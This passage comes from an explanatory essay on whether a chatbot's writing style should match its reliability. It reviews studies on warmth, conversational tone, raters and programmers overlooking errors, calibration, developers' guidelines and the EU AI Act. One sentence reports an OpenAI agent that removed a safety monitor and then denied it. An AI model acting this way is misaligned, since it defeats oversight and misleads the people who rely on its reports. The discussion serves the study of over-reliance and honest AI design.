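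Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). Someone who would otherwise agree half the time would then agree about two-thirds of the time. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads to over-reliance. But warmth also multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by 1.9, although this effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The two effects are nearly the same size, which suggests that warmth made people more likely to agree whether the answer was right or wrong, moving them from the second user in the table towards the first.

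If so, warmth should hurt users when the chatbot was wrong, help them when it was right, and make little difference overall. It did not significantly affect how many questions people got right. Because the chatbot was right 80% of the time, greater agreement should even have improved people's results, unless the warm version was also less accurate, as the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm were. This reasoning depends on an uncertain effect, since the increase in agreement with wrong answers was the only significant result among eight tests of warmth in the main analysis, although it was the one the researchers had predicted.

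People who generally trusted chatbots more also did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. Knowing about AI seemed more useful, since people who said they were familiar with more AI terms did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right.

Whether people checked answers depended mostly on habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened a page other than an AI tool for every question, and 63 never did. Neither warmth nor the correctness of the answer significantly affected checking. People who trusted chatbots checked much less often. However, the researchers measured trust at the end, so some people may have lost trust because they had checked and found mistakes.

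The chatbot supplied links with its answers, but those links made up only about 1% of the non-AI pages people opened. People who wanted to check evidently preferred to search for themselves. A developer who adds sources to every answer therefore can't assume users will read them.

In this experiment, participants who consulted another AI tool tended to give better answers, but those who opened ordinary web pages did not. The choice of questions may explain this. Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which web sources were confusing and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results. Someone who searched the web could easily find the same mistake again and feel reassured, so a search was a weaker check than a source unlikely to share the error. They also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online made people more likely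 to believe false news.

### False health advice from a talkative assistant

*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) tested whether a verification tool can offset the effect of a conversational style. The researchers told 477 people they were helping to test a new health assistant. All received false health information. One claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

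The assistant, called Aida, was either more or less conversational. The Russian newspaper Век, in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), reports that the talkative version greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter. Each person also got one of four options for checking:

- no way to check
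- a small cue that the information might be wrong, which people could not act on
- a button they had to click before they could continue
- a button they could click or ignore

People trusted the talkative Aida more. The researchers' explanation is that conversation weakens the belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. They also report that the talkative version did not seem more accurate or more objective. If that is right, people can come to trust a persona more without thinking it more competent, so a questionnaire about competence alone would miss the effect. The explanation is less settled than the effect, because in an earlier conference abstract about the same 477 people, Liao and Sundar attributed the added trust to the feeling of social presence instead.

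The cue alone did not reduce trust. Only people who clicked a button to check became less trusting. When clicking was optional, 61 of 122 people did it. Those 61 may have been more sceptical to begin with, so comparing them with the other 61 can't show the effect of checking. The group that had to click provides better evidence, because everyone in it checked, whatever their attitude.

People unsurprisingly trust a claim less after a check finds no support for it. The more useful finding is that the cue had so little effect. Many chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes, but seeing the same notice under every answer doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt.

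Every claim in Liao and Sundar's experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. They could measure something close to over-reliance but not under-reliance, so they could not show whether a compulsory check would also make people suspicious of good advice. Participants rated how credible the information was but did not have to choose a treatment.

Two other experiments compared conversation with ordinary text. Anderl and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, found that people judged information more credible when it came from a conversational agent than from static text, partly because they felt more social presence. Participants only watched or listened to what appeared to be someone else using the tools.

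*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* bears more directly on whether people can tell true information from false, because participants rated both. Overall, they found the texts about equally credible whether they read them in a conversation with a language model or in an online article. But they rated the false texts as more credible in the conversation. They still believed true texts more than false ones, but the conversation format apparently narrowed the gap.

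Making it harder for users to tell right answers from wrong ones would be worse than raising their trust in all answers, which would at least lead them to accept more right answers along with the extra wrong ones. However, the result concerns the format of a whole exchange, and a conversation differs from an article in more than its style. The effect also doesn't seem specific to AI, since a discussion forum made false texts more credible too.

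### Raters who overlook factual errors

People paid to judge AI answers also affect the answers that everyone else gets. Developers commonly ask these raters which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict their choices, and adjust the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. This training does not teach the chatbot to improve qualities that raters overlook.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) ran an early test of what raters overlook. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English. On coping with stress, for example, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day, while the one with faulty grammar gave sensible advice in sentences such as "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly".

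The judges were 377 crowd workers in the United States and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts. The models GPT-4 and Claude-1 were also judges. Each judge saw two answers to the same question and chose the better one or declared a tie.

Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. Every kind of answer starts at 1000 and gains or loses points as it wins or loses comparisons. The difference between two ratings gives the share of comparisons that the first kind of answer should win, with a tie counting as half a win:

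expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, but half as long | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Correct, with faulty grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

Crowd workers rated answers with several major errors about as highly as correct answers with faulty grammar. The false answers were 10 points ahead, an expected win rate of 51%. Experts rated the correct answers with faulty grammar 216 points higher than the false ones, an expected win rate of 78%. The expert ratings are rough because they come from only 200 of the 5,280 possible comparisons, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

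Many of the crowd workers may have read too quickly to notice much of either style or substance. That would explain their ratings at least as well as the paper's title, which suggests that they cared more about style. Their ratings imply that a polished, correct answer would beat one full of major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for experts' ratings. Wu and Aji later asked judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, crowd workers still rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as highly as short correct ones (963). They also gave answers with spelling or grammatical errors only slightly lower ratings for language.

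Crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study noticed length more easily than errors. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points, while adding several major errors lowered it by 66. Training a model on these workers' choices would therefore reward length more than accuracy. This is an inference from the ratings, since Wu and Aji did not train a model, but it is consistent with evidence from Hosking and colleagues that raters miss more errors in assertive answers.

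In 2023, GPT-4 showed the same bias as people, rating answers with major factual errors 90 points above answers with bad grammar. When asked about accuracy alone, it reversed the order, giving 1018 to the answers with bad grammar and 794 to those with factual errors. The crowd workers' judgments did not improve with separate questions.

The models that Wu and Aji used as judges are long out of date. Developers can also go beyond general questions and hurried raters by hiring specialists or by training on tasks such as programming, where software can test whether the result works. Careless rating matters most for work that only a reader can judge, such as a report or advice.

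### Programmers and well-written wrong answers

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so they might be better protected than crowd workers. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this protects them. The researchers gave 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers.

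Twelve people with programming experience, most of them students, then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with answers by people on Stack Overflow. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions the researchers had chosen. The two answers to each question had the same format. Participants could run code, read documentation and search Google, but could not look the question up on Stack Overflow. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average.

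Participants failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of the twelve said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting errors in it. With only twelve participants, they could easily have missed such a link.

The researchers state that users overlook errors because ChatGPT's answers are comprehensive and well articulated. The experiment can't establish this, because nobody saw the same wrong answers written badly. Participants may also have found it less embarrassing to cite a readable explanation than to admit they hadn't run the code. The researchers also report that people often missed errors they could have found only by running code or reading long documentation, which made the answers harder to check regardless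 of how well they were written.

Participants preferred the human answers to ChatGPT's more polished ones 65% of the time and rated them as more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21. The human answers were considerably more informal, and a larger set of human answers from the site contained far more expressions such as "btw". In this setting, casual language did not stop people from recognising the better answer. But when participants preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so choosing its answers at random would have given a wrong one about 63% of the time, and participants' preference for an answer was no sign that it was right.

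Participants correctly identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, often by its formal language and structure, but recognising the source did not protect them from its errors. Ten of the twelve said that programmers need to verify ChatGPT's answers before using them. Participants asked for links to official documentation and a way to run the code next to the answer. Running the code seems more promising, because Yazan's participants rarely opened the links they were offered.

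### Reviewers and supervisors of AI agents

Many people now review work that AI agents have done largely on their own, such as a change to a program, a financial report or a log of completed tasks. Applying these experiments to such reviewers is conjecture, because their circumstances differ from the participants'. A professional reviewer often knows the project, has automated tests and has to answer for the result. But a reviewer may also face hundreds of pages a day, while Kabir's participants had 20 minutes for a handful of answers.

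A supervisor would also be checking work from better systems. ChatGPT was wrong on about half of Kabir's questions, so a programmer who checked anything soon had a reason to keep checking. Errors by newer models are harder to find. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier chatbots had answered badly, but current models got most of them right. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 2 of every 100 tasks, a supervisor who checks 30 at random has about an even chance of finding none. The supervisor might naturally conclude that checking is a waste of effort, especially if the work reads well.

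Polish could do harm by leading supervisors to check less or to check the wrong things. A supervisor with time to check only some reports might start with the untidy ones, but if the untidiness comes from a persona, they will probably find no more faults than by checking at random.

Supervisors might check an agent's work more often if the agent seemed immature, because they would have reason to doubt its judgement. In Yazan's experiment, however, an agent's warmth did not detectably change how often participants checked, and most participants had a fixed checking habit. The experiment tested warmth rather than immaturity, and it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, a supervisor who never checks may not start because an agent uses immature language such as "lol".

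The same doubt could also lead a supervisor to dismiss a valid warning. For example, an agent that notices a problem with a company's backups could write "heads up, the nightly backup has been failing since tuesday lol" or "The nightly backup has failed every night since Tuesday." Both messages contain the same warning, but a busy supervisor might take the first for a joke or a minor matter.

A supervisor who wrongly rejects an agent's report that its work is finished loses some time, but one who wrongly rejects a warning leaves the danger in place. If an agent raises 50 warnings and 40 are valid, a supervisor who ignores 5% of them at random leaves an average of 2 real problems unsolved, and one who ignores 30% leaves 12. If an immature persona makes supervisors more distrustful, it could therefore improve their checking of ordinary work but weaken their response to warnings.

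Evidence from other settings suggests that the effect on warnings might be small. Speakers of African American English relied only slightly less on an agent that used their dialect. But a dialect is not a sign of immaturity, and those participants had nothing at stake. A supervisor may also work with the same agent for months, so its record could come to matter more than its manner, as Tobi's did, at least where mistakes are discovered.

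Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that gives professional reviewers the same AI reports in a polished style and an immature one. Some reports would contain known faults, and the warnings in them would be a mixture of valid and mistaken ones. The researchers would count how many reports the reviewers checked, how many faults they found and how many valid warnings they dismissed. Asking only how much reviewers trusted the agent would not be enough, because reviewers who trust it less might check its work better, dismiss more of its warnings or both.

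An organisation can make checking depend less on anyone's impression of the prose. It can require a check for work that could do serious harm, check a random sample of everything else, and have people judge a warning by its possible consequences before they consider how the agent phrased it. Liao and Sundar's compulsory button offers some support for required checks, since half the people who had a choice did not check at all. A required check still takes time, and a reviewer can click through it without reading, so the organisation would also need to measure how many known faults its reviewers find.

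## Whether a persona's style should match its reliability

A chatbot that is often wrong arguably shouldn't write like a professor, and one that is nearly always right shouldn't write like a careless teenager. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Users infer a persona's competence from its style.
2. That inference changes which answers they rely on.
3. Developers choose the style.
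4. Developers should not create false impressions that they can foresee.
5. Therefore, developers should make a persona's style match its reliability.

Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because a developer can prevent a false impression without matching the persona's style to its reliability. A doctor with a confident manner, for example, can keep that manner and still tell a patient that she is unsure of a diagnosis.

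### How well the premises hold up

Users infer competence from some style cues. Misspellings lowered trust in health posts, bad grammar made a robot seem less intelligent, and hedges have made speakers seem less knowledgeable. Other cues have had little effect. Sympathetic remarks hardly changed how competent a social bot seemed, and in most experiments, typos that an agent corrected didn't either. A developer therefore can't assume that a more casual persona will seem less competent. Choosing a style that suggests a particular level of accuracy would be even harder. No experiment seems to have established how a chatbot would have to write for users to think it is right 70% of the time.

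The evidence that these inferences change how much users rely on a system is weaker. First-person hedges in medical answers and an agent's use of African American English each lowered agreement by a few percentage points. Warmth had a larger effect on agreement with wrong answers. Nobody seems to have measured how typos or youth slang affect reliance on a chatbot. If style turns out to affect reliance only slightly, whether it matches the system's reliability makes little difference.

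Developers choose much of a persona's style. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in ChatGPT's release notes that an update to GPT-5.2 Instant would make responses "more measured and grounded in tone". A calmer tone could make a model seem more mature whether or not its answers improve. But companies that build products on a model also shape its style through their system prompts, and users ask for the tone they like. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can inadvertently teach a model behaviour that conflicts with the company's own guidelines. Still, a developer can notice an unintended scholarly tone in testing and change it.

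The literature on this moral premise is mostly about robots. *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (Leong and Selinger, 2019) discusses "dishonest anthropomorphism", in which a design takes advantage of people's tendency to see machines as human. One example is a robot that shuts its eyes while another sensor keeps recording. People think they have some privacy, as they would if a person's eyes were closed. A scholarly style could mislead in a similar way, because a person usually needs years of reading to acquire it, but a language model can write that way about subjects it gets wrong.

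In *Robot Betrayal*, John Danaher (2020) is more tolerant of human-like machines. He argues that a robot that seems to have an inner state, such as affection, isn't necessarily deceiving anyone if it consistently behaves that way. He worries more about robots that hide abilities they do have, as the robot with closed eyes does. His view would excuse an expert persona only if the model also got the answers right, because that is part of behaving consistently like an expert. A childish persona on a very accurate model would hide an ability, though hidden knowledge of chemistry is less of a threat to users than a hidden camera.

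Some also defend human-like style on practical grounds. *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which human-like features made customers more satisfied, particularly in online shopping and customer service. It also cites evidence that such features can make things worse for people who are distressed or want a precise solution. These findings support letting chatbots sound human in some settings, but they don't address the moral premise, because a customer can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

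A better defence is that a persona can be an open pretence, as when a user asks a chatbot to talk like a pirate. But a style can influence people who know it is artificial. The participants in Liao and Sundar's experiment knew they were testing a health assistant and still trusted the talkative version more. The moral premise therefore seems right at least for false impressions that could affect an important decision, such as an overestimate of a chatbot's medical knowledge. It matters little if a user vaguely imagines that the chatbot is nineteen.

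### Objections to matching

A system's reliability varies by task, so a persona's style has no single level to match. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how unevenly the company's coding agents perform in its own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the agents succeed without human help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. A persona that conveyed a 50% success rate would understate the agents' estimated success at monitoring by 29 percentage points and overstate it at writing that code by 25.

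The figures also change quickly. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A persona that matched the agents' reliability in March would have made them seem less reliable than they were by October, and colleagues who had learned to distrust it might not have noticed the improvement.

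A supporter of matching could reply that the style should change with the task, so that an agent sounds experienced when it reports on a training run and tentative when it hands over code. This would work better than a fixed persona, but users would have to learn what each change in style meant. They would learn more from a sentence such as "I get this kind of code right about a quarter of the time", which they wouldn't have to decode.

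Another objection is that deliberate typos would themselves be a pretence. A typo suggests that someone typed in a hurry or can't spell, and neither is true of a model that adds one on instruction. An artificial signal can be honest if people know what it means. For example, gas companies add a smelly chemical to natural gas, which has almost no smell of its own, and people know that the smell means gas. Typos have no such shared meaning, since one company might add them as a warning and another to sound friendly. They would also appear in right and wrong answers alike, whereas the smell appears only where there is gas.

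A developer could tell users that typos mean the system is often wrong, but users who have read that explanation don't need the typos, which only make the answers harder to read. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) public document on how its models should behave, includes a similar case in which a developer has told the model to use only metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The approved response gives the distance in kilometres and mentions that the model can't answer in miles. OpenAI considers the same answer misleading without that remark. By the same reasoning, a model instructed to misspell words as a warning should tell the user so, although OpenAI makes an exception for instructions that a developer explicitly marks as confidential.

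Matching style to reliability could also entrench prejudice. Imagine a company with two models, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, that has the weaker one write in African American English to lower users' expectations. Its customers would see more mistakes in that dialect than in standard English and learn to associate the dialect with unreliability. The association would be accurate for these models, but only because the company had created it, and some customers might then apply it to people who speak that way.

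OpenAI's 2025 guidelines include an example of a related unfairness. A user asks the model to score a proof by a student called Mike, which gets 5 out of 5, and then an identical proof by a student called Maria. The model must give Maria 5 as well. If a company with this rule used a dialect to mark its model's poor work, it would be teaching users to judge work by who seems to have produced it, which the rule forbids the model to do.

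Few cues would let a developer match a persona's style to its reliability without also suggesting a social group. Frequent misspellings could suggest dyslexia, and missing articles could suggest someone writing in a second language. Slang suggests youth, and many young people are competent. Hedges are the best candidate, because "I'm not sure" is literally about certainty. But a developer who relies only on hedges is mostly having the chatbot state its confidence, not matching its style to its reliability.

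Users also have legitimate preferences about tone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had 327 information workers try chatbots for seven purposes and adjust five traits with sliders: formality, personification, empathy, sociability and humour. On average, people chose a medium level of most traits. They valued formality more in customer service and coding, and empathy and sociability more in chatbots for wellbeing and gaming. People in technical jobs wanted less personification than people in business jobs.

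If developers matched style to reliability, a wellbeing chatbot might have to become colder or clumsier because it did badly in a test, and a programmer might get a chattier assistant because it did well. Users' preferences don't settle the question, since people can prefer a style that misleads them. In the embassy experiment, users' satisfaction with NAVI wasn't significantly related to whether they had found the right building. But a preference for a friendly tone conflicts with the need for accurate information only if users have to get that information from the tone.

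Any developer can easily make a model sound polished, and a developer with an unreliable model has the most to gain from doing so. Users could trust style as a sign of reliability only if somebody checked that developers were matching the two honestly. An auditor could do that by measuring each model's accuracy, but publishing the measurements would be simpler than checking that each model's style reflects them.

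### Four policies for one medical question

To compare the alternatives, suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about whether two medicines are safe to take together, and 30 of its answers are wrong. Users have time to check only 40 of the answers with a pharmacist.

| Policy | What the style or label tells the user | Wrong answers found by 40 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Persona matched to average reliability | Roughly how good the chatbot is overall | 12 |
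| Confidence stated answer by answer | How likely this answer is to be right | 24 |
| Neutral register with separate reliability information | How good the chatbot is on this subject | 12 |
| Tone chosen by the user, content fixed | Nothing about reliability | 12 |

**A persona matched to average reliability** would sound somewhat unsure or inexperienced in all 100 answers. Users would have no reason to check one answer before another, so 40 checks would find about 40% of the mistakes. The persona could still persuade users to check at all, but only if they took its style as a sign of limited accuracy rather than youth or friendliness. They might instead check less, since people liked a travel bot better after use when its label had led them to expect little.

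Matching a persona's style to its average accuracy can mislead users when accuracy varies by topic. If a chatbot is right 70% of the time about dangerous drug combinations and 95% of the time about how to store medicines, and people ask both kinds of question equally often, its overall accuracy is 82.5%. A persona matched to that figure would sound too sure about dangerous combinations and not sure enough about storage.

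**Confidence stated answer by answer** could direct checks to the answers that need them. The figure of 24 in the table assumes that the chatbot sorts its answers like this:

| | Right | Wrong | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm fairly confident" | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| "I'm not sure; ask a pharmacist" | 16 | 24 | 40% |

Users who check the 40 doubtful answers find 24 mistakes and miss 6. The benefit depends on how well the chatbot separates right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that attached "I'm 70% sure" to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its users could only pick answers to check at random. An overconfident chatbot might express doubt about only ten answers, of which six are wrong. Users who checked only those ten would miss the other 24 mistakes, and might trust those answers more because the chatbot had expressed confidence.

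This policy also depends on users heeding the warning and having a better source to consult. Someone with a headache who is told "I'm not sure" about combining two medicines can ask a pharmacist if a pharmacy is open nearby. At three in the morning they may only be able to wait, which is still safer than taking a dangerous combination.

With **a constant neutral register and separate reliability information**, the chatbot would give every answer in plain standard language, and a note beside it could state that the chatbot was right on 70 of 100 test questions about combining medicines. Users couldn't tell from the note which answers on that subject were wrong, but it could help them decide which subjects to check first. For example, users might have 100 answers about combining medicines, 30 of them wrong, and 100 about storing medicines, 5 of them wrong, but only have time to check half of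 the 200. They would find 30 of the 35 mistakes by checking all the answers about combinations, and 17 or 18 on average by choosing answers at random.

This works only if the test questions resemble the ones users ask and the developer repeats the test whenever the model changes. Users also have to notice the note, which could become as easy to ignore as the small cue in Liao and Sundar's experiment.

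No register is neutral to everyone. Standard English may seem ordinary to one reader and cold or official to another, and many readers take it as a sign of competence. Plain language may therefore still lead readers to expect more than 70% accuracy unless the note corrects that impression.

A chatbot could let users choose its tone while keeping the facts, warnings and any statement of confidence the same. One person could then get the answer in a friendly voice and another in a clinical one. Users who chose slang would know why the chatbot was writing "lol", so they might be less likely to read it as a sign of ignorance, though no experiment seems to have tested this.

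A persona's tone is hard to change without also changing the content of its answers. Training models to sound warm has made some of them less accurate, and even a light rewrite can turn "do not take these together" into "maybe skip that combo", which sounds more like a suggestion than a warning. A developer would have to test every tone on the same questions. Users could also choose a tone, such as a warm one, that makes them more willing to accept wrong answers.

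Users can't learn how accurate a chatbot is from the tone its developer chooses, so the developer would have to combine tone with another policy. Statements of confidence are the best addition if they are reliable enough, because they are the only one of these signals that can vary from answer to answer. Test results for each subject are a useful backup, and outsiders can also use them to check whether the chatbot's statements of confidence are reliable.

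### How accurate models' stated confidence is

In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues gave language models very difficult academic questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The models they tested at first typically expressed high confidence in answers that were nearly always wrong, and their calibration errors were above 70%.

The exam makes overconfidence look worse than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that leading models failed to answer. This favours questions where a model's reasoning seems sound but isn't, so a model could be well calibrated on everyday questions and still do terribly on this set. The figures also describe models from around the start of 2025, which were much weaker than current ones.

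*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on tasks such as predicting Oscar winners and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got about 14. People were overconfident too, but they adjusted their estimates better after doing a task. The sketch result shows that a model can fail almost completely at a task and still report success. Identifying sketches was an unusual weakness of one model, though, so the numbers don't carry over to medical questions.

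Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame part of the problem on how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses can therefore only gain. They suggest announcing a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

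p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than 0.9, so the model does best by answering above that threshold and otherwise responding "I don't know." The proposal would reward models for abstaining when their chance of being right is too low, although a model also has to learn to estimate p.

Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence was a better guide to accuracy than readers' own estimates. A developer could also use that confidence, rather than the model's habits of phrasing, to decide when the chatbot should write "I'm not sure".

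In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* listed the calibrated expression of uncertainty, alongside personality and safety boundaries, as a behaviour that may need its own training techniques and can fail in its own ways. Statements of confidence also have to be honest. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An agent that misreports its actions could also misreport its confidence, even if its internal estimate is good.

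For the medical question, a developer would need to know how often the chatbot is right when it expresses confidence about combining medicines. The developer could measure this by comparing the chatbot's answers to a few thousand questions about medicines with pharmacists' answers, but couldn't infer it from results on exams and sketches.

### What developers' rules say about tone

OpenAI distinguishes tone from truthfulness in its March 2026 account of the Model Spec. Tone and style are defaults that the context can change, so a model may become more casual with a casual user without being told to. Truthfulness and objectivity are stronger defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI's reason is that they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". It also promises never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products.

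In October 2026, OpenAI went further in the same direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version of the guidelines organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI is retiring most of its detailed guidance on style, and style should adapt to people's preferences. Honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty. Constantin adds that the model should not tell people what they seem to want to hear.

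These rules come closest to the approach in which users choose the tone and the model states its confidence separately. They leave a gap, because a scholarly tone can suggest expertise even if every sentence is true and every doubt is stated. The rules are also a goal, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow them.

It isn't always clear what counts as style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI removed guidance about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity under the heading of style, writing that "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire". This matters for any policy that lets users change the tone but not the content. If kindness includes asking a worried user whether they have already taken both tablets, switching to a blunt tone may remove that question along with the polite words.

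In one example from its 2025 guidelines, OpenAI considers a user who gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. OpenAI rejects the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension." The approved reply explains that orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure, is the typical cause, lists things that can bring it on, suggests standing up slowly and describes when to see a doctor. The rejected reply may well be right, but it doesn't tell the user that there are other possible causes.

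OpenAI's rules also discourage empty caution. In an example where a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, OpenAI rejects a reply that only disclaims expertise and lists what the user should consider. The approved reply also declines to give direct advice, but it points out that most people do better with broad index funds and offers to look up analysts' reports. According to the same rules, ChatGPT displays a general reminder to check important facts, separately from the model's responses. This reminder gives users basic information about reliability, but it includes no figures and doesn't distinguish between subjects.

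OpenAI also lets users choose a personality for ChatGPT, which by the end of 2025 offered preset styles such as Professional, Friendly and Quirky, along with controls for warmth and emoji. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the company's guidelines, including those on honesty, factuality, personality and style. Testing each of these separately wouldn't show whether a personality setting changes the content as well as the style. A developer would need to measure factual accuracy under every setting.

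Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals more directly with false impressions. It says Claude should not express more or less confidence than it has, or create false impressions through misleading implication, selective emphasis or framing, even when each statement is technically true. Companies that build on Claude may still give it a persona with a different name and personality, as long as it doesn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's document mainly sets rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue.

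Anthropic's rule about implication could cover a persona that sounds like a consultant physician but is right 70% of the time. But Claude would have trouble applying the rule, because during a conversation a model usually has no measure of its accuracy on a subject or of how a particular user is reading its tone. The company that writes the persona can measure both. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to propose making a less reliable model sound less mature.

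### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions over-reliance only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls "automation bias". Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Neither duty concerns writing style. A provider could give its system a polished persona and still comply if it gave overseers suitable information and training.

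Other parts of the Act apply more widely. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A chatbot can meet that requirement and still give a false impression of its expertise. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company that designed a fake doctor to sell a dangerous treatment might break this rule, but an ordinary chatbot probably wouldn't break it merely by sounding more knowledgeable than it is.

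The duty about over-reliance would protect few of the people in the medical example. Software that gives medical advice is high-risk under the Act mainly if it counts as a medical device and needs an independent assessment under EU law. That depends largely on what the manufacturer intends it for, so a general-purpose chatbot will often not be high-risk, even if thousands of people ask it about their medication.

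As of December 2026, the duty also does not yet apply to makers of medical chatbots. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027 for AI in medical devices and other products that already need such an assessment, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest.
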